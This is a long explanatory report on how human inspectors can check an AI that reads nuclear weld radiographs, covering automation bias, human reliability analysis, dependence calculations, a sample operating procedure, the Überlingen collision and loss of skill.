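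Explanations have helped people catch errors in AI advice less than many designers hoped. Stein reports a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. The citations in the dermatology study may have had a similar effect, since they looked like evidence even when they supported a wrong answer.

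Training helps somewhat, depending on what people practise. According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate failures of the automation than when instructors only warn them that it can fail. Neither method removes the bias, and Tan cites a review which concluded that training alone does not prevent either kind of error. For radiographers, the equivalent would be practice on films that the AI has wrongly cleared, preferably the AI's own misses. This would probably help, but the aviation results don't show how much.

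Organisations most readily try to solve this problem by adding a second person, but in the experiment that tested this, Stein reports that teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities the automation had failed to flag. Each member may assume that another has checked, and two people who have seen the same "no defect" result have the same reason to relax. The experiment does not rule out that a second radiographer could help if they read the film without seeing the AI's result or the first reading, because they would have nothing to defer to.

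A sense of personal accountability worked better. In the experiments that Stein cites, people who felt responsible for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely complying with a procedure gave no such protection. This suggests that a written requirement is not enough, since an inspector can tick "AI result reviewed" for every film without looking at any of them. To get the benefit of accountability, an organisation has to make inspectors answerable for how well they check, which is difficult to do without also punishing them for the misses that even careful people make.

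Several other measures are still proposals. After watching their participants, Amazu and colleagues recommended that a control-room AI hide its suggestions at first and let operators choose whether to see them. They did not test this arrangement, and it could delay help in a fast-moving fault. Stein recommends structured independent verification and periodic reviews without AI, partly to slow the loss of skill over months of use. Both seem sensible, but neither comes with a measurement of its effect on how many AI errors people catch.

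### From the laboratory to a high-hazard plant

Some of the most pessimistic results probably exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments with clear automation bias had used online workers on tasks in which they had no knowledge or stake. When domain experts did a task that matched their real work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker, and some studies found none. Experienced radiographers reading familiar welds should therefore do better than students watching unfamiliar gauges. It is uncertain how much better, because the lung pathologists were also experts doing their own work and still let most of the AI's errors through.

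Inspection also allows more time, but the study of tumour cells gives little reason to think this would solve the problem. Time pressure did not change how often experts in that study followed wrong advice, though it made the resulting errors larger. This result is descriptive and comes from a small number of cases. Stein argues that slow work also carries risks, because reviewers get used to a reliable AI over months and gradually stop sampling the evidence behind its results. That argument draws on studies of other settings, since few nuclear reviewers have worked with AI for long.

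How often people catch an AI's errors probably depends more on the effort of checking than on the time available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Checking a weld the AI has cleared takes more work than checking one it has flagged, so people are likely to check cleared welds less, even though any crack the AI missed would be in one of them.

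Experiments may also overstate how often operators catch errors. Participants have to answer every case and know that someone is recording their answers. A radiographer with 400 AI-cleared films on a Friday afternoon may not open some of them. Few laboratory studies can measure this, because they require participants to look at every case.

The hardest difference to allow for is how rarely a good AI fails. Dratsch's radiologists got wrong suggestions in almost a third of cases, so they had many chances to learn that the advice was unreliable. Stein argues, plausibly but without measurements, that an aid that is right 95% of the time may cause its worst failures after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. The closest measurements come from research on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers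 missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They had no AI advice, so the rarity of the targets alone raised the miss rate.

Because AI errors are rare, it is also difficult to study how often people catch them. Testing inspectors against the weld proposal's target, 90% detection at 95% confidence, would take at least 29 cracks that the AI had missed. If the AI misses one crack in 50, it would have to process 1,450 cracked welds to produce them. The organisation can collect misses and put them all into one trial, but then the inspectors see errors far more often than they would at work, and probably look harder. A more realistic test would hide a few known misses among the ordinary films over many months. This would disrupt the inspectors' work, and the organisation would have to make sure that no planted film entered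 a real weld's record.

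## How much risk reduction a human check can be credited with

In the experiments, doctors and pathologists caught some of the AI's errors and missed others. If a safety case relies on an inspector to find cracks that an AI has missed, the operating organisation has to estimate how often the inspector will miss them too in order to calculate the risk.

### From a task to a probability

Engineers use human reliability analysis to find the human actions a safety case depends on, work out how they could go wrong and, where necessary, estimate how often they will. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for its inspectors, puts description before estimation and starts with task analysis, which breaks an operator's job into steps to find the information, time and skill each step needs and the errors that are likely.

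For a weld film, the inspector opens the image, checks its quality, looks along the weld, compares any mark with the acceptance criteria and records the result. At each step, the analyst asks what could go wrong and what would reveal it. The software can detect a mismatched weld number if the inspector opens the wrong film, but nothing reveals the error if the inspector overlooks a faint line. ONR also wants analysts to consider deliberate shortcuts, such as signing for a film without opening it, and to study the job as people actually do it.

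The analyst then looks for performance shaping factors, which are features of the task, equipment or surroundings that make people do better or worse, such as a long shift or glare on the screen. The analyst completes these steps before estimating a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), a British method from 1986, illustrates the last step. The analyst picks a generic type of task with a starting error probability, then multiplies it for each condition that makes errors more likely. Routine, highly practised work starts at 0.02. A signal that is hard to pick out from its background can multiply this by up to 10, and the analyst judges how much of that effect applies. If the analyst chooses 40%, the multiplier is 1 + 0.4 × (10 − 1) = 4.6, and the error probability is about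 0.09. If the analyst instead classes film reading as complex work that demands great skill, the starting probability is 0.16, and the same multiplier gives 0.74.

ONR expects a second analyst to arrive at a similar result, and film reading could easily fail that test. ONR also asks organisations that take a probability from a database to show that it came from conditions similar to their own. It warns against relying on operating records alone, because they tend to undercount failures. This problem is severe in weld inspection, where inspectors cannot record the cracks they miss.

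When a safety case relies on several human actions in one sequence of events, ONR expects the analyst to account for how one failure affects the next, and then to apply a lower limit to the combined failure probability. Suppose three people each check a valve and each fails once in 100 times. Multiplying these rates gives one failure in a million, but overwork or careless management could weaken all three checks at once. ONR tells its inspectors to look closely at any claimed failure probability below 1 in 100,000, whether for one action or several combined.

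### Figures for people at computer screens

Many methods of human reliability analysis date from control rooms with dials and switches. ONR commissioned Frazer Nash's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020) to examine whether they still work for computer displays. It describes a 2010 assessment in which three established methods were roughly ten times too optimistic compared with published data on people using computers.

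Frazer Nash collected 67 published error probabilities, mostly from nuclear work. Their geometric mean was 0.02, and the middle 90% of the fitted distribution ran from 0.002 to 0.4. The consultancy suggested these ranges for testing how sensitive a risk calculation is to human error:

| Kind of task | Suggested range of error probability |
|---|---|
| Judgement or diagnosis | 0.1 to 1 |
| Judgement or diagnosis, with support that practical trials have shown to work | 0.01 to 1 |
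| Simple action, such as operating a control on the screen | 0.001 to 0.1 |

Deciding whether a faint line is a crack is a judgement, so an assumed miss rate of 10% is at the favourable end of the first range. An organisation that wants to claim a lower rate would need to run its own trials. Frazer Nash found no general case for claiming an error rate below 0.001 for any task at a computer.

These ranges are a consultancy's advice, not ONR policy. Frazer Nash warns against using its data for best estimates because the studies rarely described how difficult their tasks were. In one experiment it reviews, Massaiu and Fernandes (2017) asked 16 licensed reactor operators questions about a plant's state, using conventional panels and digital displays. The type of question affected the error rate more than the type of display did, which suggests that difficulty matters a great deal. Specialists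 had designed the displays, so the result does not show that a poorly designed display is harmless.

### The process industries' credit for an alarm response

Chemical and oil companies often use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often an initiating event will occur, then multiply that frequency by each independent protection layer's probability of failing when needed. Suppose a reactor loses cooling once in 10 years. The alarm and the operator's response to it, counted as one layer, fail one time in 10, and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The reactor then bursts about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

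The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives the conventional failure probability of 0.1 for the alarm and response, on condition that the layer is independent. Engineers can adopt this round figure without measuring anything about their own operators. The Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, notes that the two standard books on the method, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, both allow human protection layers and set criteria for them.

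The 0.1 figure also covers failures other than the operator's. According to *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, the instrument must work, nobody may have disabled or suppressed the alarm, and the operator must know what to do and do it correctly. The operator must therefore fail less than 10% of the time for the whole layer to achieve 0.1. For example, if the instrument fails 1% of the time, the alarm is suppressed 2% of the time and the operator fails 7% of the time, the layer fails about 9.8% of the time.

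Three conditions matter most:

- **Independence**: the fault that starts the accident must not also disable the alarm. If one sensor both controls the cooling and triggers the alarm, its failure removes the cooling and the warning together.
- **Time**: The Petro Solutions cites a common guideline of at least 30 minutes for control-room operators to intervene before the hazard occurs, and perhaps 60 for operators out on the plant. ONR advises caution with curves that predict operators' reliability from the time available, because at least two have proved invalid.
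- **Training**: the Process Improvement Institute wants companies to validate the success rate by testing and periodic refresher training. The same consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute (2010), also warns that the figure holds only while the company controls conditions such as fatigue.

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classifies alarms that help prevent major accidents as "highly managed alarms", which need more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than ordinary ones.

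An inspector who checks an AI is comparable to an operator responding to an alarm when the AI has flagged the film. The AI acts as the alarm, though the layer's failure probability must then include the cracks it does not flag. When the AI has wrongly cleared a film, no alarm sounds, so the comparison does not justify giving the inspector the same 0.1. The AI's failure is both the fault the inspector needs to correct and the reason the inspector has not been warned, and the independence condition is meant to exclude this overlap.

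### When one failure makes another more likely

Dependence is the degree to which one check is more likely to fail because another has already failed. The best-known formulas for it come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out in draft before the final edition of 1983. Let N be the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong before it. If the person has just failed at the preceding task, THERP raises N as follows:

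| Level of dependence | Probability of failure after an earlier failure | Weight on certain failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 14.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Each formula is a weighted average of N, the person's normal failure rate, and 1, which represents certain failure. At high dependence the two have equal weight, so the result is at least one half even if N is 0. Better training in reading films would therefore bring little benefit unless it also reduced the dependence.

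THERP's formulas describe successive human tasks, such as setting one instrument wrongly and then the next, so applying them to a person who checks an AI is an analogy. An AI does not get tired or misread a procedure, and an inspector who sees its verdict is influenced differently from someone repeating their own mistake. The handbook has separate figures for people who check other people's work, but these do not cover AI either. In the 1983 edition, a checker on a routine task misses an error about 10% of the time with written materials and 20% without.

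The form of the equation carries over easily, because any failure rate between N and 1 can be written as a weighted average of the two. The five weights are harder to carry over. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights never had a documented basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

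Yang and Park estimated the weights from students' errors while starting up a simulated reactor. The values for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, well above THERP's low and moderate levels. But each value comes from only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and all eight pairs had at least one such trial, which tends to push the estimates up. In a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst considers how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. This suits a human check on an AI better, because the analyst has to name the reason for the dependence before giving it a number.

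In weld inspection, a human inspector tends to miss the same defects as the AI for at least two reasons. The first is automation bias, where the inspector sees "no defect" and looks less carefully. In its 2022 guide, ONR calls this kind of effect human-system dependence and asks analysts to look for it. The second is that some cracks are hard for both of them to detect, which creates dependence even if the inspector never learns the AI's verdict.

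To see how large the second effect can be, suppose that 10% of cracks are faint. The AI misses 41% of the faint cracks and 1% of the clear ones, or 5% overall. The inspector misses 55% of the faint cracks and 5% of the clear ones, or 10% overall. Within each group, their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2.3% of all cracks, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives 0.5%. The inspector misses 46% of the cracks that the AI missed, which is close to THERP's high dependence, even though the example includes no automation bias.

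Hiding the AI's verdict until the inspector has decided would therefore remove only part of the dependence. A different inspection method, such as ultrasound, could reduce the rest, because a crack that is faint on a radiograph may reflect sound well.

### The crack example, worked through

Suppose an AI misses 5% of cracks, an unaided inspector misses 10%, and the inspector reads every film. On flagged films, the inspector also dismisses 2% of the real cracks as scratches or shadows. The AI flags 95% of cracks, so these dismissals add 0.02 × 95% = 1.9 percentage points to the cracks that stay in service. The table shows the result for each level of dependence.

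| Dependence | Share of the AI's misses that the inspector also misses | Cracks missed by both | Cracks left in service, with wrong dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| High | 55% | 2.75% | 4.65% |
| Complete | 100% | 5% | 6.9% |

Even with zero dependence, the inspector only about halves the share of cracks left in service, from the AI's 5% to 2.4%. An analyst who considered only the check's failure probability of 0.1 would have claimed a tenfold reduction. Most of the difference comes from the wrong dismissals, which a calculation leaves out if it treats the person purely as a safeguard.

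At complete dependence, the plant misses more cracks with the inspector than it would by acting on every flag. On these assumptions, the inspector has to catch at least 38% of the AI's misses to make up for the cracks he or she wrongly dismisses. The lung pathologists let through 78% of the AI's errors and caught 22%, which would not have been enough. This comparison counts only missed cracks. Inspectors also reject false alarms, which spares repair crews unnecessary work and radiation exposure.

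The dismissals may be easier to reduce than the joint misses. If a second radiographer has to agree before anyone releases a flagged weld, and agrees with half of the wrong dismissals, the dismissals' contribution falls from 1.9 points to 0.95. The total at zero dependence is then about 1.5%.

Reading only a sample of the cleared films deserves very little credit as a way of catching individual cracks. If the inspector reads one cleared film in five, the AI's misses on the other four pass unreviewed. The share of all the AI's misses that gets through is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% at zero dependence and 91% at high dependence. Including dismissals, between 6.0% and 6.5% of cracks stay in service.

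### What it takes to support the number

This calculation depends critically on the share of the AI's misses that the inspector also misses. Frazer Nash concluded that no established method can predict such errors of judgement from published data, so organisations have to measure them in simulations or real work.

Suppose an organisation wants to claim that the inspector misses fewer than 10% of the cracks the AI missed. If the true figure were 10%, the inspector would catch 29 in a row with a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Twenty-nine catches in a row therefore support the claim with 95% confidence, if the films are a fair sample of the AI's misses and the results are independent. Claiming fewer than 1% with the same confidence requires 299 catches in a row. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the claimed failure rate.

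| Claim about the share of AI misses that the inspector also misses | AI misses needed, all caught | Cracks needed to produce them if the AI misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 100 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 580 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 5,980 |

If one weld in 100 is cracked, collecting 580 cracks would take about 58,000 films, and the plant would also have to confirm by another method which welds are cracked. Few plants could wait for that many natural failures. Most would need seeded tests, with known AI misses hidden among ordinary films, and might have to collect those misses from several plants.

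An inspector can also fail the test while meeting the requirement. Someone who overlooks only 5% of what the AI missed has a 23% chance of catching all 29. If the organisation decides beforehand to allow one failure, it needs 46 films. It cannot keep adding films until the inspector passes, because the confidence level assumes that the number of films and the pass mark were fixed in advance.

A set of 29 readings may amount to fewer than 29 independent pieces of evidence if the readings share inspectors or films. If ten inspectors read the same three films, the trial shows little about how they would do on other films, and if one inspector reads 29 films, it shows little about how her colleagues would do. A useful trial needs a variety of inspectors and films, which usually means more than 29 readings.

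The organisation needs fewer cracks to test for wrong dismissals, because the AI flags most cracks. To support a rate below 2%, inspectors would have to uphold 149 correct flags without a wrong dismissal, which takes about 157 cracks. When dependence is low, wrong dismissals are the larger source of missed cracks, so it would be odd to omit this test because attention has gone to the AI's errors.

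Claiming a smaller risk reduction takes far less evidence. Five catches out of five are enough to claim that the inspector misses fewer than half of the cracks the AI misses. With the assumed dismissals, that would leave at most 4.4% of cracks in service. An organisation that can accept this figure should not claim a larger reduction.

### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

A critic could say that these calculations make guesses look scientific. The THERP weights have no documented basis, two analysts using HEART can reach estimates for the same task that differ by a factor of eight, and the 2% rate for wrong dismissals is an assumption. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2010), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, a review and critique of the field, note that the early methods treated people like any other component. Unlike a relay, an inspector can change how she works after a near miss,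 so her failure rate is not fixed.

The criticism is fair if someone reports "1.1%" as a finding. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities should be adequate for judging the relative merits of different arrangements and for rough comparisons among plants. Used this way, the worked example is informative despite its uncertain inputs. If the safety case allows 7% of cracks to stay in service, every level of dependence is acceptable and the plant doesn't need to establish which one applies. If it allows 4%, dependence must stay well below the high level, and the trial should test whether it does. If it allows only 1%, the plant has to change the design of the inspection, because wrong dismissals alone exceed the limit even when the inspector's misses are fully independent of the AI's.

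A safety case that relies on the claim that "the inspector will correct the AI's errors", without giving a failure probability, in effect assumes that the probability is zero. That assumption is less defensible than any row in the table. Stein makes the same point about AI in safety reviews, arguing that what matters is whether anyone catches the AI's error when it occurs.

The more serious danger is that an organisation uses a number in place of the work that should have produced it. It might set the inspector's failure probability at 1, show that the risk is still tolerable, and conclude that it need not study the inspector's task. Complete dependence is a sound cautious assumption, and until there are trial results it is the only level of dependence that needs no evidence. But ONR does not accept that the study can be skipped, because a tolerable risk must still be as low as reasonably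 practicable, and a cheap change to the screen or the workload might help the inspector find cracks that the calculation assumes will be missed.

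## Writing the operating procedure and keeping it valid in use

Suppose an organisation makes only the modest claim that its radiographers miss fewer than half of the cracks that the AI misses. In the trial supporting this claim, radiographers read each film before seeing the AI's result, at a steady pace, with one version of the software. The trial gives no evidence about people who work differently. The organisation therefore has to make the trial's conditions part of daily practice and notice when practice departs from them.

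### From the claim to the instruction

Two conditions of the British nuclear site licence connect the safety case with daily work. Condition 23, which requires the safety case, also requires the organisation to identify the limits and conditions necessary for safety and to keep within them at all times. Condition 24 requires written instructions for every operation that may affect safety. ONR expects a clear distinction between the limit and the arrangements for keeping to it. For the weld films, the limit might be that no weld enters service while its film is unread or shows a suspected crack, and the instructions would tell the radiographer how to keep to it.

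Safety cases are often weak where they depend on operating procedures. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) criticise design safety cases that refer loosely to "standard operating procedures" or treat them as an assumption. They propose marking each place where the design argument depends on what happens in use, and attaching a separate argument there with evidence from operation. One example is an insulin pump that is safe only in routine use. In a hospital, the evidence for routine use is the hospital's insulin procedures and audit reports on whether staff follow them. For a child at home, it is the parents' training material and records of three-monthly check-ups. With this method, staff need to read only the part of the safety case that their work affects. Fenn and colleagues illustrate the method with examples, so its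 value in a working plant is still uncertain.

The next step for the weld films is task analysis, which can reveal requirements missing from the instruction "the radiographer reads every film". An analyst who watches radiographers at work might find that the AI's verdict appears as soon as a film opens, and that a careful reading takes six minutes. The screen must therefore hide the verdict until the radiographer has recorded a reading. The workload must also be limited, because 60 readings take six hours of an eight-hour shift.

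ONR expects the instructions to state who must do what, when and under what circumstances, how to tell that each action has succeeded, and what to do after a breach. It also recommends putting only one action in each sentence. Trainers then work from the instructions, which must not assume any skill the trainers have not taught. Before relying on the procedure, the organisation tries it out in a simulator or, if that isn't possible, has users walk through it. This trial has a different purpose from measuring detection rates, because radiographers who read films very well may still be unable to follow a badly ordered procedure.

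### A sample procedure

The sample procedure below applies to the weld types in the trial, and its numbers are illustrative. The radiographer on shift carries out each line unless it names someone else. A line is a requirement if the claim about risk would fail without it.

| Line | Instruction | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the start of the shift, compare the AI version on the screen with the approved version. If they differ, release no welds and tell the supervisor. | Requirement | The trial covered one version |
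| 2 | Read no more than 60 films in a shift. Leave the rest for the next shift. | Requirement | The trial used this workload |
| 3 | Check the weld number and the image-quality gauge. If either is wrong, reject the film and order a new exposure. | Requirement | Nobody can find a crack on the wrong film or an unreadable one |
| 4 | Read the whole weld before opening the AI's result. Record "crack", "no crack" or "cannot judge". | Requirement | The trial measured readings made this way |
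| 5 | Work from left to right in overlapping sections. | Advice | Other ways of searching may work as well |
| 6 | Open the AI's result. Hold the weld at once if you or the AI found a crack, or if you cannot judge. | Requirement | A finding protects nobody until someone acts on it |
| 7 | Release a held weld only if two radiographers agree that the film shows no crack. Otherwise order an ultrasonic test. | Requirement | One person may wrongly dismiss a real crack |
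| 8 | If anyone asks for an earlier release, keep the hold. | Requirement | The radiographer needs to know which instruction to follow |
| 9 | Sign when the record contains your reading, the AI's result and the decision to hold or release. | Requirement | Later checks on the claim need all three |
| 10 | If a weld has entered service with its film unread or a hold in force, tell the shift manager at once. The manager starts the plant's procedure for an uninspected weld within an hour. | Requirement | The plant has left its safe limits |
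| 11 | Describe any unusual mark that could help the next reader. | Advice | The claim does not rely on these notes |

Whether a line should be a requirement depends on the evidence. If every radiographer in the trial searched from left to right, the organisation does not know how well other methods work, so line 5 should be a requirement until it finds out.

A radiographer who reads 60 films a day does not need this sheet in hand for each one. ONR lets organisations vary how people use a procedure according to the task's safety significance, the potential for error and the user's experience. People follow some procedures step by step every time, keep others nearby and check them at intervals, and consult others only when they need to. Releasing a held weld is rarer than reading a film and a mistake is more serious, so step-by-step use could be justified for lines 7 and 8.

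The screen can enforce line 4 by hiding the AI's result until the radiographer has entered a reading. ONR's advice on computerised procedures allows software to evaluate steps only by fixed logic, such as yes or no, with all the data available to the operator. Unlocking the result once a reading has been entered meets that condition, but having an AI judge whether the radiographer read the film carefully enough would not. ONR also wants operators to choose the procedure themselves, be able to interrupt it safely, and have a backup if the software fails.

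### The collision over Überlingen

Line 8 specifies what the radiographer does when instructions conflict. The crews of a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft had no such clear rule on the night of 1 July 2002, when the two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board.

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder signals. If a collision threatens, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory" to each crew, telling one to climb and the other to descend. On these aircraft the pilots had to fly the manoeuvre, so TCAS was decision support, although it isn't AI.

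*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), from the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute before a Tupolev and a Boeing collided. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet and controlled from Zurich, where one controller was working at two screens. At 21:34:49 he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, just as he finished speaking and the pilot began to descend, TCAS instructed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the instructor in the right-hand seat replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who had no display of TCAS advisories, then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending and collided about 35 seconds after the advisories.

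The Tupolev's manual supported following either the advisory or the controller. It prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory, but it also described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions and called the response to an advisory a "recommendation". It told crews to contact the other aircraft before following the advisory, although TCAS allows only five seconds for a response. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) were no clearer. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement, while a better warning against contrary manoeuvres appeared in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the accident.

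Training had not resolved the contradiction either. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course that covered theory and practice in a parked aircraft, but they had never trained for an advisory in a simulator or, according to their airline, received one in flight. Their certificates showed that they knew the system but did not establish that they could choose between conflicting instructions in a few seconds.

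In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO revised its procedures for pilots in November 2003. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, from the aviation training site Code7700, confirms that ICAO now gives TCAS priority over controllers. In 2004 the BFU asked for better training, automatic transmission of advisories to controllers, and the same rule in all of ICAO's documents.

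Pilots did not always comply, even though the rule was clear. In a 2007 analysis of radar data from the Boston area, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found that only about one response in eight was as prompt and strong as TCAS assumes, and that in about a quarter of cases the pilots moved in the opposite direction to the advisory. Some of them may have seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. Airbus later developed an autopilot mode that flies the advisory, and European regulators first approved it for the A380 in 2009. This moves the response up the order of preference, from a person to automatic equipment, though crews still have to supervise it and take over if it fails.

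### What makes a human claim expire

The evidence for a procedure can stop applying even if the procedure doesn't change. The table lists five ways this can happen for the claim about radiographers.

| What changes | Example | Record that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer installs a new version | Software version for each film, compared with the version in the trial |
| The inputs | An ageing scanner produces paler images | Image-quality measurements, weld types and the share of flagged films |
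| The workload | A manager raises the quota | Films per person per shift |
| The skill | Radiographers seldom find a crack without help | Results on known flaws without the AI |
| The practice | People open the AI's result first | Order and time of entries, and observation of real shifts |

A model update can weaken the human check even if the model improves. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 1,000 cracks, mostly in thick welds. The radiographers learned to check thick welds closely and caught 30 of the 50, which left 20. The new version misses 40, but these cracks are scattered over welds that nobody suspects, so the radiographers catch 15, which leaves 25. After an update, the organisation therefore has to repeat the trial of its radiographers as well as the tests of the software.

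The inputs can change without anyone intending it. Adelard points out that an AI's performance depends on how often different inputs occur as well as on their range. If a plant that used to inspect new welds begins to inspect mostly old ones, the AI's error rate may rise even though every film is still within the tested range. After months of good results, radiographers may go on trusting it. Developers can make a model less sensitive to such changes by training it on a wider variety of films, but it may lose some accuracy on the usual ones.

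Workload and staffing pose a problem because an organisation may have bought the AI to change them. Adelard notes that AI can be attractive for increasing throughput or employing less skilled people. Both make the operator less likely to have the time or knowledge to spot an error. A business case that depends on reading more films per shift than the trial allowed therefore contradicts the safety case.

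### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence on loss of skill after AI is introduced comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at several medical centres where doctors had begun to use an AI that marks adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

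The study was observational, so it doesn't establish that the doctors had lost skill. They may have made less effort without the AI, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. For a safety case, the result would be harmless only if a difference between the patients explained it. A drop in effort would be nearly as bad as a drop in skill, since either would leave the plant with a weaker check when the AI is unavailable.

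Aviation offers some indirect support. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. They also cite simulator research in which pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control the aircraft better than they retained the mental skills needed for manual flight. Reading a weld film is mostly a mental skill, so relying on automation may weaken it more than it weakened the pilots' control of the aircraft.

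Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. To keep an active licence, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All licensed operators also take an operating test every year. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days. A similar rule could require radiographers to read a certain number of films each month with the AI switched off. Meeting that minimum would not show that they can find flaws, so the organisation would still need to test them on known ones.

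A better AI may make this problem worse. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for staff practice only as far as it reduces expected losses. With a weak automated checker, the organisation keeps its staff in practice and detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, the benefit of routine practice is too small, so the organisation stops it. The organisation then detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker fails. These figures come from assumptions, not from observed organisations, but the mechanism is plausible, and the monthly detection rate would not reveal it while the AI kept running.

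Retraining staff after a failure does not help with the films they read before the training takes effect. In the same model, if staff lose 10% of their capability in each period and new training takes four periods to become effective, the organisation must start with 37% more capability than it needs. It can also accept more false alarms during the interruption. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. A plant whose AI is down could likewise tell radiographers to hold every doubtful weld, though this would require more ultrasonic tests.

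### Why a logged approval is weak evidence

A log entry with a name and a time shows that somebody pressed a button, but does not establish that they read the film. If the log shows that a radiographer approved 400 films in an hour, she spent nine seconds on each and cannot have read them properly. If it shows six minutes for each, she might have read every film or might have been doing something else. Tan makes the general point that a recorded acceptance does not establish that the accepted work is correct, and that reviewing everything in the same way does not by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which specification. ONR asks for a sign-off that is meaningful to the person who signs, with clarity about what that person is checking and how.

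The record in the sample procedure is more useful because it includes the radiographer's reading from before she saw the AI's result, so an analyst can compare the two. If radiographers in the trial disagreed with the AI on 4% of films, 1,000 ordinary films should produce about 40 disagreements. A radiographer with none is probably copying the AI's results, perhaps by looking at a colleague's screen. A normal rate of disagreement would be reassuring but would not show that she finds the cracks that the AI misses. The organisation needs seeded tests to check that, because the record does not include cracks that everyone overlooked.

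Tan also shows how an organisation can stop favourable results from passing without evidence. In a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, the calculated stresses were favourable, but a check he had specified beforehand had not shown that the calculation was precise enough, so the workflow did not record a pass and referred the result to an engineer. A weld procedure can likewise hold the weld when a reading is missing, instead of treating the empty field as agreement.

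Records are least helpful when everyone has agreed on a shortcut. At Zurich, the duty schedule assigned two controllers to the night shift, but one of them went to rest when traffic was light. The BFU found that management had known of this and tolerated it for years. An auditor who read only the schedule would have thought both were working. In May 2001 the same controller, again working alone, had already allowed two aircraft to come too close together. The company held a 30-minute discussion with him and added a distance scale to the radar screens, but controllers went on working alone at night.

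*Final Report*, a separate review of the accident, found that the Swiss air traffic organisations had well-documented safety procedures but lacked the experience and staff to carry them out. It identified two earlier incidents they could have learned from. To find a shortcut like this one, somebody has to visit on an ordinary night and ask staff how they do the work. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the organisation treats their answers as a reason to examine the procedure. At Zurich, they might have taken the shortcut because the schedule gave them no other way to take a break.

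### Whether strict procedures suppress judgement

People who write a procedure cannot foresee every situation, and a skilled operator may do better by departing from it. For example, a radiographer may notice the same odd shadow on a series of films from one welder and want to check that welder's earlier work before finishing today's 60 films. If managers judge her by her compliance, she will probably finish the films first.

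A radiographer who departs from the procedure to follow up an odd shadow has seen something that its author did not foresee, so not every departure should be treated as an error. Such cases are a weaker reason for writing a looser procedure, because it would also permit departures for worse reasons, as when a radiographer skips her own reading to save time at the end of a long shift.

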